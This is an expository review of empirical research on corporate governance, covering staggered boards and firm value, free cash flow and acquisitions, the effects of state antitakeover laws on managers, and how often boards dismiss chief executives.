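Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, used lists of 1,400 to 1,800 companies, published every two or three years between 1990 and 2002. They compared companies in the same industry, allowing for size, age and other provisions that favour managers. Companies with a staggered board in their charter were worth about 6 per cent less, a total of 350 billion dollars across all such companies in 2001. A later version of the paper found a larger effect, which Amihud and colleagues put at roughly 17 per cent.

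Low value might lead companies to adopt staggered boards, rather than result from them. A company whose shares have fallen is easier to take over, so its board has a reason to seek protection. Bad managers also reduce a company's value, and they have more reason to seek protection because they are more afraid of losing their jobs. Either way, protected companies would be worth less even if the protection had no effect on value.

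One of Bebchuk and Cohen's two answers to this was to compare staggered boards set up in the charter with the roughly one in ten set up in the bylaws. Shareholders can usually change the bylaws on their own, but changing the charter needs a proposal from the board. A bylaw therefore gives directors the same staggered terms with far less protection, and companies with bylaw boards were not worth less. The comparison is clever, but the bylaw group was small. For the later years in the draft, the margin of error for bylaw boards stretches about as far as the estimate for charter boards, so the difference between the two is uncertain.

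Their other answer relies on timing. Shareholders rarely approved new staggered boards in the 1990s, so whether an older company had one late in the decade mostly depended on a decision made before 1990. Companies that already had one in 1990 were worth less between 1995 and 2002, even after allowing for their value in 1990, according to *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but a manager in the 1980s could still have foreseen years of decline and sought protection before the share price reflected it. Bebchuk and Cohen therefore claim only "suggestive evidence" that staggered boards reduce value in their published article (2005).

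Amihud and colleagues repeated the comparison for up to 2,961 companies between 1990 and 2013. With Bebchuk and Cohen's method, companies with staggered boards had a Tobin's Q about 2 per cent lower. When they also allowed for differences such as profit margins, growth and how easily the shares trade, the estimate fell to 1.5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. It was close to zero once they allowed for the other five provisions from the 2009 index as well. They found that companies with growing sales, high margins and rising share prices were less likely to have staggered boards, so the earlier comparison was partly between successful companies and struggling ones.

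Blocked takeovers cannot account for a loss as large as 17 per cent, which is a further reason to doubt it. Amihud and colleagues cite an estimate by Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon that removing a staggered board's deterrent effect on bids would raise a company's value by only 1.1 per cent. Most of a 17 per cent loss would have to come from what protected managers do when nobody is bidding.

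### Following the same company over time

Another way to deal with differences between companies is to compare each company with itself over time. Suppose one company never has a staggered board and always has a Tobin's Q of 1.6. Another has a Q of 1.2, adopts a staggered board, and sees its Q rise to 1.25. Someone who compares the two companies will conclude that staggered boards go with low value, while someone who follows the second company will conclude that they increase value.

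In data from 1978 to 2011, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2014), in *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, found that companies with staggered boards were worth less than others, but that Tobin's Q rose by 3.7 per cent when a company adopted one and fell by the same amount when it gave one up. Low value significantly predicted adoption, which would explain why comparing different companies and following the same company over time gave opposite answers. The increase was larger at companies that spent more on research or had more intangible assets, as one would expect if protection encourages investments that outsiders find hard to judge.

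Two other results fit less well. The increase was no smaller for staggered boards set up in the bylaws, or before 1985, when Delaware had not yet approved the poison pill. Cremers and colleagues took this as evidence against entrenchment, because adoption should do more harm where the protection is stronger. But it is equally a problem for their own explanation, that a staggered board commits shareholders to be patient, because shareholders who can repeal a bylaw whenever they like have committed to very little. If weak and strong protection go with the same increase, something else may have changed at these companies at about the same time.

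A later summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016), adds that the link was no stronger at companies with more short-term institutional investors. This counts against the popular idea that staggered boards help by holding off impatient shareholders, but it is consistent with the bonding argument and with Stein's, which depends on shareholders being badly informed rather than impatient.

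Comparing a company with itself controls only for differences that stay fixed. Over twenty years a company can change its products and managers, and those changes may affect both its value and its choice of board. Amihud and colleagues also found an increase in value over the full period, of 3 to 4 per cent in most versions. To limit this problem, they split the period in two and compared each company with itself within each half. These estimates ranged from a 2 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise, and none was statistically significant.

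They concluded that a staggered board has no significant effect on average. That is a fair reading, but their data contained only 61 adoptions and 297 removals, and splitting them in two made a real effect of 2 or 3 per cent hard to detect. They also stressed that some companies may gain and others lose even if the average effect is zero.

### The Massachusetts law of 1990

The best way to avoid these problems is to study companies that did not choose whether to have a staggered board. In March 1990 the British company BTR made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and ceramics, offering 50 per cent more than the share price a month earlier. BTR also planned to replace Norton's directors at the next annual meeting. Norton's managers asked the state for help, its employees burned the Union Jack, and the governor compared the bid to the British invasion during the Revolutionary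 War. In April the legislature imposed a staggered board on every company incorporated in Massachusetts. Less than two weeks later, Norton agreed to sell itself to a French company for more than BTR had offered.

Norton's shareholders did well out of the delay. To find out how other companies fared, Daines and colleagues matched each of 57 Massachusetts companies that had not previously had staggered boards with two similar companies from other states, and compared the two groups from 1984 to 1997. Before the law, the two groups' values had moved together. In the seven years after it, Tobin's Q rose by 14.3 per cent at the Massachusetts companies relative to the others. The Massachusetts companies also invested more, obtained more patents and became more profitable.

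Companies that were young or spent heavily on research rose in value by 17.7 per cent, while the others gained almost nothing. Stein's argument implies this pattern if outsiders find new technology hard to judge. The changes were strongest at innovative companies that stock analysts followed, which Daines and colleagues think had been under the most pressure from Wall Street. But analysts also inform investors, which should reduce the problem Stein describes.

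Half of the 57 companies were in information technology, which did well in the 1990s, so Daines and colleagues checked whether this explained the result. The gain was about the same when they matched each company with companies in the same industry that were incorporated in California. They also looked at 33 Massachusetts companies that the law did not affect, mostly because they already had staggered boards, and found no gain among them. These checks are useful, but only ten of the 33 were in information technology. Because the study covers one law in one state, it is hard to rule out some other change that helped young Massachusetts technology companies in particular.

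Investors at the time did not expect a benefit. An earlier study by Daines found that the affected companies' share prices fell when the law passed, though another researcher found no significant change. If the law raised values by 14 per cent, investors took years to notice, and those who bought the shares in May 1990 should have done unusually well. By the end of 1997 they had made 320 per cent, compared with 281 per cent on the matched companies. The difference is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is small for a few dozen volatile shares.

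| Study | Companies and years | Comparison | Change in value with a staggered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bebchuk and Cohen | 1,400–1,800 per list, 1990–2001 | Between companies | About 6% lower |
| Cremers and colleagues | Large sample, 1978–2011 | Same company over time | 3.7% higher |
| Amihud and colleagues | Up to 2,961, 1990–2013 | Both methods, with more controls and shorter periods | No significant effect |
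| Daines and colleagues | 57 affected and 114 matched, 1984–1997 | Before and after a law | 14.3% higher |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different kinds of companies. The average Massachusetts company in the study was smaller than about four-fifths of those on Bebchuk and Cohen's lists. Daines and colleagues found that, on those lists, staggered boards were associated with a Tobin's Q about 11 per cent higher at small, young companies whose shares seldom traded, and about 3 per cent lower at the rest. This finding is consistent with the Massachusetts results but is weaker evidence, because these companies chose whether to stagger their boards.

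There is less evidence on large companies from events they did not choose. In 2010 one Delaware court weakened some companies' staggered boards, and within two months another court restored them. Cohen and Wang found that share prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards were harmful, mainly at companies worth more than a billion dollars. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov adjusted the data and methods and found no significant effect.

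Protection therefore probably helps some young companies with projects that outsiders cannot judge, and probably does modest or no harm to large, established ones. Institutional investors have acted roughly in line with this. The number of S&P 500 companies with staggered boards fell from 300 in 2000 to 54 in 2020, while new companies still often go public with them. The protection is hard to remove once a young company matures, because shareholders cannot take a staggered board out of the charter until the directors it protects agree to propose the change.

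## Whether managers with small stakes build empires

Large, mature companies often earn more than they can usefully invest. Their managers can return the surplus to shareholders or keep it in the company, and their choice is some evidence of whether they prefer an empire or a quiet life.

### More cash than good projects

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers are inclined to spend free cash flow, the cash that remains after a company has paid for every project likely to earn the return its investors require. Spending it on growth brings managers power and pay, as in Marris's model, and creates the senior posts they need if they reward subordinates with promotions. If they pay the cash out to shareholders instead, they have less to control and must ask investors for money the next time they want to build something large.

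Suppose a company takes in 100 million dollars a year and has good projects for only 30 million, so its free cash flow is 70 million. Its investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, but the chief executive spends the 70 million on a business that earns 5 per cent. That business brings in 3.5 million a year, which is worth 35 million to investors, so the shareholders lose 35 million. If the chief executive owns 1 per cent of the shares, his part of that loss is 350,000 dollars, and he has a new division to run.

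Jensen's remedy was debt. If the company borrows 600 million at 10 per cent and hands the money to its shareholders, it owes 60 million a year in interest and has only 10 million left to waste. A promise of higher dividends would be weaker, because the board can cut dividends, whereas unpaid lenders can take the company to a bankruptcy court. But in a bad year, if the company takes in only 80 million, it has 20 million left after interest and cannot pay for all 30 million of good projects. Heavy debt therefore suits companies with steady cash flow and poor growth prospects. Fast-growing companies need it less, because they have to ask investors for money anyway.

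The problem could affect a large part of the economy. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* reports that companies old enough to be returning cash to shareholders dominate the stock market.

The oil industry was Jensen's main example. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the oil companies made huge profits. But customers began to use less oil and exploration became more expensive, so the industry needed to shrink. It kept drilling, although its discoveries in the early 1980s were worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought a manufacturer of electrical equipment and a maker of office machines.

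Investors seem to have thought that the oil companies were drilling too much. Jensen cites John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that oil companies' share prices tended to fall between 1975 and 1981 when they announced more spending on exploration, whereas share prices in other industries tended to rise when companies announced more investment. Still, the oil managers may have honestly misjudged the future price of oil, and Jensen attributed some of their failed acquisitions to bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry.

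He also reviewed how share prices reacted when companies changed their financing. Most deals that replaced shares with debt or other fixed claims raised the share price, by between 2 and 22 per cent over two days, and most deals in the other direction lowered it. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, which explains some of the gain. But prices also rose when companies replaced ordinary shares with preferred shares, which usually pay a fixed dividend and bring no such tax saving. The free cash flow theory can explain this, but another possible explanation is that managers buy back ordinary shares when they know the shares are underpriced.

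### Eleven companies that won lawsuits

A company with plenty of cash often has good prospects too, so heavy spending by rich companies does not prove waste. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for companies that had received money for reasons unrelated to their current business. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost legal awards between 1980 and 1986. They dropped cases that might have changed a company's prospects, such as disputes over products it still made, and kept the eleven winners whose awards roughly equaled or exceeded a normal year's operating income.

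Four of them had won antitrust cases against AT&T. Pennzoil received by far the largest award, 2.3 billion dollars from its rival Texaco after tax and legal fees. The median award equalled 22 per cent of the winner's assets. Most of the winners had poor prospects (their median Tobin's Q was 0.52), so managers who acted for the shareholders would have returned most of the money.

The median company did not raise its dividend, and most of the eleven had more long-term debt three years after the award than before it. The median company increased its yearly investment by only 6 per cent of the award, but over the next few years it spent about as much as the whole award on acquisitions. The companies in the worst trouble moved furthest from their old business. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection agency, then disposed of two of its three new businesses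 within two years. UNC Resources, a uranium company, began training pilots and repairing turbines.

An explanation more favorable to the managers is that investors had given these companies too little money because they could not tell good projects from bad ones. This fits Jamesbury, a mechanical equipment maker that built a plant for new products and whose market value rose by more than its award. It may also explain why several winners closed operations. San/Bar, for example, dismissed 45 per cent of its employees and may not have been able to afford the severance pay earlier. But it does not explain a telephone equipment company's interest in oil wells.

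Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the managers were trying to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves in charge. A raider can break up a company with cash in the bank more easily than one with several odd businesses. The managers' aim was therefore narrower than growth for its own sake, which fits with their closing old plants while buying new businesses.

Two companies, Howell and Jamesbury, did pay large parts of their awards to shareholders, and in both, managers and their families owned a lot of stock. This is consistent with the idea that small stakes encourage waste, but two companies are very little evidence. The sample is small and consists mostly of struggling businesses, so it cannot show what a large, successful company would do with a windfall.

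### Buyers who lose their shareholders' money

Acquisitions provide much larger samples. In *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (1999), Jarrad Harford estimated how much cash each company would normally hold and looked at those that held far more. They were more likely than other companies to make acquisitions, and more likely to buy in a different line of business. Their bids destroyed about seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held, and operating performance declined after the mergers. These findings fit the free cash flow theory. The loss is measured per dollar held, though, and most of the excess cash may have gone unspent.

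The largest losses came soon afterwards. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz reported in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005) that the shareholders of buying companies lost 240 billion dollars around the announcements of acquisitions between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. In the 1980s they had lost 7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar. Without 87 very bad deals, however, the buyers' shareholders would have gained in the later period.

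The companies that made these deals had extremely high share prices, and many paid with their own shares. Investors may have taken such an offer as a sign that the buyer's shares were overpriced. If so, part of the loss corrected that overpricing and had little to do with the purchase. Jensen had expected purchases paid for in shares to come mostly from companies short of free cash flow. The losses of 1998 to 2001 are therefore weak evidence for his theory, but they show how much a few executives can lose when investors have great confidence in them.

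In *Corporate Governance and Acquirer Returns* (2007), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied whether takeover defences make bad purchases more likely. Across 3,333 acquisitions between 1990 and 2003, buyers with more defences had lower share returns when they announced a deal. Returns were higher for buyers in competitive industries and for those whose chief executive did not also chair the board. This is consistent with protected managers building empires but, as with the governance indices, the explanation may be that bad managers adopt more defences.

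### Executives who believe in their own deals

A manager may also overpay because he thinks he has found a bargain. Richard Roll proposed in 1986 that hubris explains many takeovers. Suppose a company is worth 100 and five bidders value it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic bidder wins by offering slightly more than 110, so he overpays.

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate tried to separate overconfidence from self-interest by looking at when chief executives used their stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's job and much of his wealth depend on one company, so once his options are worth a lot, he usually does well to use them, sell the shares and spread his risk. If he holds on much longer, he probably expects the price to keep rising. Chief executives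 who held on this long had 65 per cent higher odds of making an acquisition. When they announced one, their company's shares fell by 0.9 per cent on average, compared with 0.12 per cent for other buyers.

Chief executives who knew they were wasting their company's money would have little reason to keep so much of their own in it. Good private information could also explain why they hold their options, but then investors should have welcomed their acquisitions more than those of other chief executives, and investors did not. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore fairly good, although an overconfident chief executive may also enjoy running a large company.

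The effect was greatest when the purchase took the company into a new business and needed no outside finance. Cash lets an overconfident executive act without persuading a lender or investor, so heavy debt would restrain him just as it would a selfish one. Giving him more shares might not restrain him, because he already expects the deal to raise the value of his shares.

### What protected managers did with their plants

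A sample of acquisitions leaves out managers who never buy anything. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied what the average manager does when he has less to fear from a takeover, using the business combination laws that thirty states passed between 1985 and 1991. These laws made a raider who bought more than a set fraction of a company without the board's prior consent wait three to five years before merging with it or buying its assets. Raiders often repaid their loans by selling parts of the target, so the wait made many bids hard to finance.

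The state where a company is incorporated determines which law applies to it, wherever its plants are. Suppose two plants in New York belong to different companies, one incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and the other in California, which did not pass one. Both plants face the same local economy, but the law protects only the first plant's managers. If the yearly chance of closure falls from 9 to 6 per cent at the Delaware company's plants and from 9 to 8 per cent at the California company's, the estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 2 percentage points.

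This comparison addresses the objection that states may pass such laws when local business is changing for other reasons. Roughly three-quarters of the companies had plants in more than one state. Bertrand and Mullainathan combined Census Bureau records of individual plants with company accounts for 1976 to 1995, for a total of about 224,000 yearly observations.

| Measure | Usual level | Change after a law |
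|---|---|---|
| Pay of production workers | $7.60 an hour | About 1% higher |
| Pay of white-collar workers | – | About 4% higher |
| Yearly chance that a company closes or sells a plant | 9% | About 2 points lower |
| Yearly chance that a plant is newly built or bought | 6–7% | About 2 points lower |
| Return on capital | 21% | 0.8 points lower |
| Number of plants, employment and output | – | No significant change |

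Managers opened fewer plants once they were safer. If they had wanted empires, like the managers in the models of Baumol, Marris and Williamson, they should have opened more. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that the average manager prefers a quiet life. Closing a plant may mean fighting a union, opening one means finding a good project and perhaps learning a new industry, and higher wages can prevent conflict with workers. The only sign of empire building was that staff numbers at head offices and other support offices grew by roughly a tenth, though this estimate is imprecise.

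Productivity also fell, and by more after two years than after one. This counts against the idea that protected managers make better long-term investments, at least in the average manufacturing company, and against the hope that workers who feel safer will do better work in return.

The result for closures is firmer than those for openings and return on capital. Closures did not begin to fall until the laws passed, but openings were 1.7 percentage points higher than usual the year before, so companies may have brought some projects forward. The fall in return on capital almost disappeared when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for large and small plants faring differently each year.

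Bertrand and Mullainathan also had to explain why studies of acquisitions so often find empire builders. Wilbur Lewellen, Claudio Loderer and Ahron Rosenfeld had found in 1989 that acquiring companies' shares did worst when their managers owned the least stock, as the empire-building view predicts. Bertrand and Mullainathan replied that any sample of acquisitions overrepresents empire builders, because they make more acquisitions than other managers. Suppose ten managers out of a hundred make five bad acquisitions each, and the other ninety make fifty sound ones between them. Half of all acquisitions are then bad, although nine in ten managers made no bad ones.

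### Slack in industries with little competition

Competition may restrain managers who have little to fear from a takeover. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether the same laws had different effects in different industries. They measured competition by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. The score is 0.5 for two companies with half the market each and 0.1 for ten equal companies, so a low score means strong competition.

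They studied nearly 11,000 companies between 1976 and 1995. After a law passed, the average company's return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points, from a usual level of about 7.4 per cent. It fell by 1.5 points in the fifth of the sample with the least competition, and by only 0.1 in the fifth with the most. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak. Investment and acquisitions did not change. Managers again seem to have been avoiding arguments, this time with suppliers, unions and departments that wanted larger budgets.

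Giroud and Mueller found no sign that managers had changed their accounts instead of their behaviour. Laws passed late in a company's financial year had little effect on that year's profit, as one would expect if costs took time to rise. When newspapers first reported a law, the shares of affected companies also fell by 0.54 per cent in less competitive industries, but hardly moved in more competitive ones.

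Jensen and Meckling argued that a monopoly's owners have as much reason to watch their managers as other owners do. These results suggest that monopoly owners are not as good at it, or that competition helps keep managers in check at other firms. The results also imply that the same weak board may do a lot of harm in one industry and almost none in another.

### Managers who play safe

Managers can work hard to avoid risk. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, studied the same laws and found that protected companies became less risky. Their share prices fluctuated about 5 per cent less, and they held 13 per cent more cash. They also made 27 per cent more acquisitions than similar companies, which suggests that their managers were not idle. About two-thirds of the additional acquisitions took them into new industries.

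Buying an unrelated business makes a company safer. Suppose a company with a 20 per cent chance of a disastrous year buys another with the same risk. If the two risks are independent and either business can carry the other through, the company is in trouble only when both have a disastrous year, a chance of 4 per cent. Shareholders gain little, because they could have bought shares in both companies themselves. The chief executive gains more, because he can't spread his risk across several jobs. Purchases of unrelated businesses lowered the buyer's share price by 1.2 per cent on average. Managers who bought more companies were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

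Empire builders would also have bought more companies, so Gormley and Matsa examined which managers bought them. Purchases rose only at companies with below-median cash flow and above-median debt, where the risk of failure was greater. Under Jensen's theory, the buyers should instead have been managers with plenty of cash and little debt. Purchases also rose only where managers owned more of the company than the median, and most strongly where the chief executive was under 55 and had a long career to protect.

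This complicates the idea that small stakes are the problem. A larger stake gives a manager more reason to work hard, but it also ties more of his wealth to the company's survival. Gormley and Matsa found that companies where managers owned little or debt was low tended to become less profitable after a law, as the quiet-life view predicts.

The three studies of these same laws disagree about acquisitions, however. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected companies bought fewer plants, Giroud and Mueller found no change in acquisitions, and Gormley and Matsa found a large increase. Gormley and Matsa blame the earlier studies' methods. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for local conditions by comparing each plant with the average of the others in its state, because a fuller set of controls was too much to compute. The samples also differed, since Bertrand and Mullainathan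 counted only manufacturing plants, but the result clearly depends a lot on the method.

### Whether the laws changed anything

More than forty further papers had used these laws by 2015. Many lawyers thought this research was misguided, because a company whose board can adopt a poison pill at any time already has a "shadow pill", so a state law that makes bids somewhat harder adds little. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan made this argument, then re-examined three influential studies and traced their results to faulty data or research design.

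Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, accepted part of the criticism. They pointed out that thirty-eight states had earlier passed a very strict kind of takeover law, which lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against one in 1982. In Massachusetts, for example, managers were well protected from 1976 to 1982, exposed to takeovers until 1989 and protected again afterwards. A study that treats all the years before 1989 as exposed will therefore misclassify the years from 1976 to 1982.

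This weakens Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings less than one might expect. They repeated their main comparisons using only the years from 1987 onwards, when the earlier laws were no longer in force, and found similar effects on wages, plants and productivity.

Other problems remain. States passed several kinds of takeover law at about the same time, many companies had their own defences, and some had lobbied for the laws that protected them. Executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought such lobbying helped their case, because a law passed for one company is an outside event for all the others. That reasoning does not cover the company that lobbied for the law.

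Karpoff and Wittry repeated standard tests of seven measures, including profitability, investment and cash, while allowing for these problems. Business combination laws no longer had a significant effect on four of the seven. For five of the seven, the main effect was among companies that had lobbied for the laws. None of the effects was significant at companies with their own defences, as one would expect if the laws added little to a poison pill.

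Even so, Karpoff and Wittry thought researchers should keep using the laws, with better controls. They argued that the laws do add protection, partly because directors who use a poison pill may suffer for it. When Gormley and Matsa applied several of the recommended controls, leaving out companies that had lobbied and allowing for other laws and court rulings, their findings did not change. The falls in share prices, though small, also suggest that investors did not think the laws were redundant.

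Baker (2021), in *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, raised a more basic objection to the method. Because states passed their laws at different times, the standard calculation sometimes compares newly protected companies with others that have been protected for years. Suppose one state's law starts in 1985 and another's in 1990, and each lowers profitability by one more percentage point every year from then on. Between 1989 and 1990, profitability falls by one point in both states, so a researcher who compares the second state with the first will conclude that the second state's law did nothing. If the older law's effect is growing faster, the researcher may even conclude that the new law raised profitability.

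Using newer methods that avoid such comparisons, Baker found no reliable effect of the laws on common measures of company performance and behaviour. Even with the data and basic model of earlier research, differences between protected and unprotected companies often appeared at the wrong time for the laws to have caused them.

Baker's result seriously weakens studies of whole companies, including those of Giroud and Mueller and Gormley and Matsa. It less directly weakens the plant-level evidence of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who obtained similar results when they left out Delaware or the states that never passed a law. But they used the same kind of comparison, so their results need to be tested again with the newer methods. Baker's result is also weak evidence about what managers want, because if the laws gave managers no extra safety, nobody has observed what they would do with it.

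### Free cash and safe jobs

The evidence on cash does not depend on these laws. Managers who have cash they don't have to justify to investors often spend it on acquisitions, especially when their own industry offers few good investments. The lawsuit winners, the oil companies and Harford's cash-rich buyers all did this. Some of these managers probably wanted a larger company, some wanted to keep a failing one alive, and others overrated their own judgement. The sums can be very large, but the worst losses came from a small number of deals.

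Protecting managers from removal has less certain effects, and there is little evidence that it makes the average manager expand the company. If the studies of the laws are even roughly right, managers in industries with little competition let wages and overheads rise and put off hard decisions, while managers of companies in danger looked for safer businesses to buy. A manager with spare cash and a secure job could do either, so these studies do not show which he would choose.

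The link with small shareholdings is weaker still. Lewellen and his colleagues found the worst acquisitions where managers owned least, but Gormley and Matsa found the increase in acquisitions only where managers owned more than the median. A manager who owns little bears less of the loss from any kind of waste, but that does not by itself make him want growth, and many managers with tiny stakes seem to have been content with the company they had.

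## How often failing managers are removed and how they resist

Even a rich owner may find it hard to dismiss a manager who wants to stay. John D. Rockefeller Jr. found this in 1929, when he set out to remove Colonel Robert Stewart from the Standard Oil Company of Indiana. He was displeased with Stewart over some transactions that had come under discussion while Harding was president. Rockefeller had 14.5 per cent of the votes, including those of his family and charities.

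Stewart refused to resign or share the company's proxy machinery, and Means describes how each side sought votes. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers to guard against technical mistakes. Stewart, who had the board's support, appealed to the 16,000 employees who owned stock. During the contest, the company declared a stock dividend that gave shareholders one new share for every two they held. Each shareholder still owned the same fraction of the company, but Means thought such a gift could have a great psychological effect.

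Four days before the election, each side claimed to be ahead, one in votes and the other in number of shareholders. Rockefeller won by about 5.5 million votes to 3.0 million, or 65 per cent of the votes cast, and Stewart left the company. About 1.3 million of Rockefeller's votes came from his own block. The roughly 4.2 million from other shareholders would have been enough to defeat Stewart. The block mattered more as a reason to pay for the fight than as a source of votes. With 14.5 per cent, Rockefeller would break even if Stewart's removal raised the company's value by about seven times what he spent. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad would have needed a gain of 294 times the amount spent.

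The people in control can charge their defence to the company, so a challenger who owns shares pays for his own campaign and part of the one against him. If a company spends 100 dollars on keeping its chairman, a challenger with 14.5 per cent of the shares bears 14.50 dollars of that, while a chairman with no shares bears none of it.

### What a low dismissal rate can mean

A board can dismiss a chief executive without a campaign of this kind, but rarely does. *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025) found that 3,627 North American companies dismissed about 3 per cent of their chief executives a year between 1994 and 2019. Boards forced out 1,260 of the 5,005 who left, or about a quarter. The risk of dismissal was highest in a chief executive's early years in the job, at about 4 per cent, and generally declined after that.

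This seems low given how much a chief executive's ability matters. Lyman estimates that a median-sized company's yearly cash flow is $155 million higher under a chief executive at the 95th percentile of ability than under one at the 5th. Entrenchment would explain why boards dismiss so few chief executives, but they may also choose well in the first place. The threat of dismissal may be strong enough that executives work hard to avoid it, which would also keep dismissals low. Or directors may be unable to tell a bad chief executive from an unlucky one.

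Suppose half of all candidates for chief executive are good managers and half are bad. A good manager has a bad year 30 per cent of the time, and a bad manager has one 50 per cent of the time. A good manager earns the company 40 million dollars a year more than a bad one, and replacing the incumbent costs 80 million. After two bad years in a row, the chance that the incumbent is a bad manager rises from 50 to 74 per cent. A replacement would be better on average, but would earn the company only about 47 million more over the next five years, which is less than the cost of replacing him. A board that cared only about the shareholders would wait for five bad years in a row before dismissing him, and even a bad manager has only a 3 per cent chance of starting with five bad years.

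Actual boards seem to learn slowly too. Lyman estimates that about 40 per cent of a board's initial uncertainty about its chief executive remains after fifteen years. Boards therefore sometimes reward luck, and about one in four chief executives at the 90th percentile of pay is less able than the average replacement.

### What directors seem to think a dismissal costs

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, tried to separate entrenchment from these other causes. In his model, a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is and dismisses him when the expected gain exceeds the cost of replacing him. Large companies dismissed about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006, so Taylor looked for the cost that would make the boards in his model dismiss chief executives at the same rate.

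Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that boards behaved as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion. About $300 million was a real cost to the company, including severance pay, search fees and the disruption when other senior managers leave. The other $1 billion reflected the directors' personal reasons for avoiding a dismissal. They might lose a business ally or a golfing friend, or dislike the time and stress of making a change. They might also care more about working with someone they found comfortable than about the share price.

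If a chief executive will probably earn the company $50 million a year less than a replacement would over the next ten years, keeping him will probably cost shareholders $500 million. They would benefit from replacing him even if doing so cost $300 million. Directors who act as if replacing him would cost $1.3 billion will keep him. They will dismiss a chief executive only if keeping him would probably cost the company more than $130 million a year over the same ten years.

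The size of this private cost is uncertain. Taylor writes in a summary of the paper that boards act as if a dismissal costs shareholders "at least $200 million", a minimum far below $1.3 billion. In the model, boards without a private cost would dismiss 13 per cent of chief executives a year instead of 2, and shareholder value would rise by 3 per cent. Profitability would rise by only 0.5 per cent, because boards already dismiss the worst managers. Most of the additional dismissals would involve people who were bad but not terrible, and companies would pay for replacements more often.

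Taylor found that directors' private cost of firing a CEO was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500. This fits poorly with the view that scattered shareholders leave managers secure. Ownership is most dispersed at the largest companies, so if dispersion were the main reason boards protect managers, the private cost should have been highest there. Taylor suggests that directors of well-known companies worry more about their own reputations, as Fama and Jensen had expected outside directors to do.

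Some protection from dismissal may also help a company recruit. When a dismissed chief executive finds another company to run, it is typically about 90 per cent smaller than the last, so fewer able people might want the job if boards dismissed 13 per cent of chief executives a year. Taylor's model measures what shareholders lose by protecting a chief executive they have already hired, but leaves out any benefit from offering that protection when they recruited him.

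Lyman estimates that average executive pay would fall by 9.1 per cent without entrenchment, even though executives with safer jobs might be expected to accept less. A board that rarely dismisses anyone loses one way of motivating its chief executive and has to offer more performance pay instead. Entrenchment adds about 907,000 dollars a year to the pay of chief executives in the top fifth by ability, and 45,000 dollars to the pay of those in the bottom fifth.

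### Departures that only look voluntary

All these estimates depend on knowing who was dismissed. Companies do not have to say why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. Researchers therefore classify departures as forced or voluntary using press reports, the timing of the announcement and the executive's age. Under the most common set of rules, almost nobody aged 60 or over counts as dismissed.

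Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, did without this sorting and asked how many chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well. They assumed that chief executives of the most successful companies leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as retirement, and that this background rate applies everywhere. If *T* is the chance that a chief executive leaves in a given year and *B* is the background rate, the chance that poor performance causes a departure is:

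(*T* − *B*) ÷ (1 − *B*)

About 18.7 per cent of chief executives left each year in the worst-performing tenth of companies, compared with 7.7 per cent in the best tenth. The formula gives (0.187 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077), or about 12 per cent a year in the worst tenth. The denominator allows for chief executives who would have left anyway.

Jenter and Lewellen applied this method to 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011 and attributed 38 per cent of them to poor performance. This figure is cautious because even in the best-performing tenth, some managers might have stayed if results had been better still. A second method, which also estimates performance-related departures at successful companies, gives 55 per cent. Earlier studies had typically classed 13 to 21 per cent of departures as forced.

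Both estimates may still be too low. Investors who expect a dismissal can bid up the share price, just as they can when they expect a takeover, which makes a failing company look better than it is. Directors also see signs of failure that researchers cannot measure.

These findings weaken the argument that chief executives become steadily more entrenched. Under the usual rules for classifying departures, the yearly chance of a forced departure falls from 4.6 per cent in the second year to 1.0 per cent from the seventeenth year on. The chance of a departure caused by poor performance falls only from 7.0 to 5.3 per cent. Long-serving executives are older, so the usual rules probably count many of their dismissals as retirements.

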